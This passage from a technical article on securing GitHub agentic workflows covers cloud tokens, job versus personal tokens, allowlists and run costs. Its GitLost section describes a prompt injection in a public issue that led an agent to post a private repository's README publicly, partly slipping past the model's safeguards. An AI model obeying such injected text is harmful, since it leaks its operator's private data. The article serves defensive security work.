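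The same applies to short-lived cloud logins. A job with the permission `id-token: write` can ask GitHub for a token and exchange it for access to a cloud account. GitHub points out that this permission doesn't let a workflow change the repository, and the compiler accepts it without a declared output. But any process in an ordinary job can request the token, so an agent there may have access to the cloud account even without a stored key.

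### GitLost and cross-repository access

Sometimes the sensitive material is the code or documents that the agent can read. Levi's *GitLost*, a July 2026 report from the security company Noma, describes an agentic workflow that responded to issues in a public repository. The workflow could also read the organisation's private repositories and post public comments. A prompt injection in an issue led the agent to publish a private repository's README file in a public comment. Noma used its own repositories, so the test didn't expose another company's data.

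This workflow had all three properties in Meta's rule. Holding back the write didn't help, because the workflow's author had allowed the agent to comment. The model's safeguards blocked some versions of the request but not others.

Levi treats the leak as a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, because the system failed to separate its operator's instructions from untrusted text. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* also describes it as a critical vulnerability. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) puts more of the blame on the workflow's broad permissions and notes that GitHub's guidance already recommended minimal permissions.

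GitHub didn't respond to questions from The Register, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Noma had proposed a documentation warning about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub hadn't added it when the article appeared.

Misconfiguration is the better explanation for this leak, because without access to private repositories, the agent would have had nothing private to publish, whatever it did. But GitHub's tool let a workflow read private repositories and write to a public one, a dangerous combination that software could have recognised. A warning would have helped authors who didn't know the rule against it.

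The Next Web also reports that the flaw has no fix in code. Prompt injection in general has none, but software can still block this kind of leak by tracking where information came from. In March, GitHub had announced plans for controls based on whether a repository is public or private. Rojas reports that the October release added enclaves, which are meant to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. A company that needs such a workflow should test the enclaves with a private repository that contains only a harmless marker phrase.

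### Job tokens and personal access tokens

GitHub gives each job its own token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`. Many older workflows instead use a personal access token, which someone creates in their own account and stores as a secret.

| | Job token | Personal access token |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as | The workflow | The person who created it |
| Works until | The job ends | It expires or somebody revokes it |
| Covers | The repository that runs the workflow | Every repository its creator included |
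| Permissions | Set in the workflow file, separately for each job if needed | Set when its creator made it |
| Upkeep | None | Storing it, replacing it and remembering who owns it |
| Can its changes start other workflows? | Usually not | Yes |

A job token couldn't have read Noma's private repository, so the workflow must have had a broader credential. If an agent needs a second repository, a GitHub App token limited to those two repositories is safer than a personal token.

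Agentic workflows once required a personal token for Copilot's model requests. By June 2026, GitHub recommended using the job token instead in repositories owned by an organisation with a Copilot plan. The header line `copilot-requests: write` turns this on, and GitHub then bills the organisation instead of an individual. If the organisation's policy doesn't allow this, the workflow fails when it calls the model. Claude and Codex still require keys from their own providers.

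The last row of the table can be inconvenient. If the workflow opens the agent's pull request with the job token, the repository's tests may not start until a person triggers them. Teams sometimes use a personal token to avoid this. A GitHub App token also starts the tests, without giving the workflow all of a developer's permissions.

The agent's job should have a read-only token even if that token lasts only a few minutes.

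### What the separation costs

The comment on issue 17 passes through at least five jobs, and another job summarises the results. Each job may have to wait for a runner, so a one-line answer can take minutes. GitHub's project page shows six sample runs of an issue-sorting workflow from September and October 2026. Five took about three minutes each and used 31 cents of AI Credits on average. The sixth ran for almost ten minutes, reached its limit and cost about a dollar. These amounts exclude runner charges.

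Human approval takes longer, so it suits rare changes such as releases better than routine labels.

The firewall will also block some legitimate requests. A build might download a compiler from a host that isn't on the allowlist, and the agent may then waste much of its budget looking for another way to get it. GitHub provides ready-made lists for common sources such as npm and Python packages, but a company has to add its own servers. The same allowlist controls which links the agent can see in issues, so adding a domain to let the agent read a customer's link also lets it send data to that domain.

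Some tasks are hard to separate into a reading stage and a later writing stage. Creating two linked issues is manageable, because the agent can use a temporary ID for the first until GitHub assigns its number. Repairing a failed deployment is much harder. The agent has to make a change, see how the live system responds and decide what to do next, but in this design its run ends before the first change takes effect. Starting a new run for each attempt would be slow, and the agent would lose much of what it had learned.

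For a task like that, the team can withhold untrusted input from the agent instead. The agent would read only the company's own code and logs, after somebody has checked that the logs contain no customer text. If the agent needs customer text to solve the problem, an engineer should approve each change to the live system.
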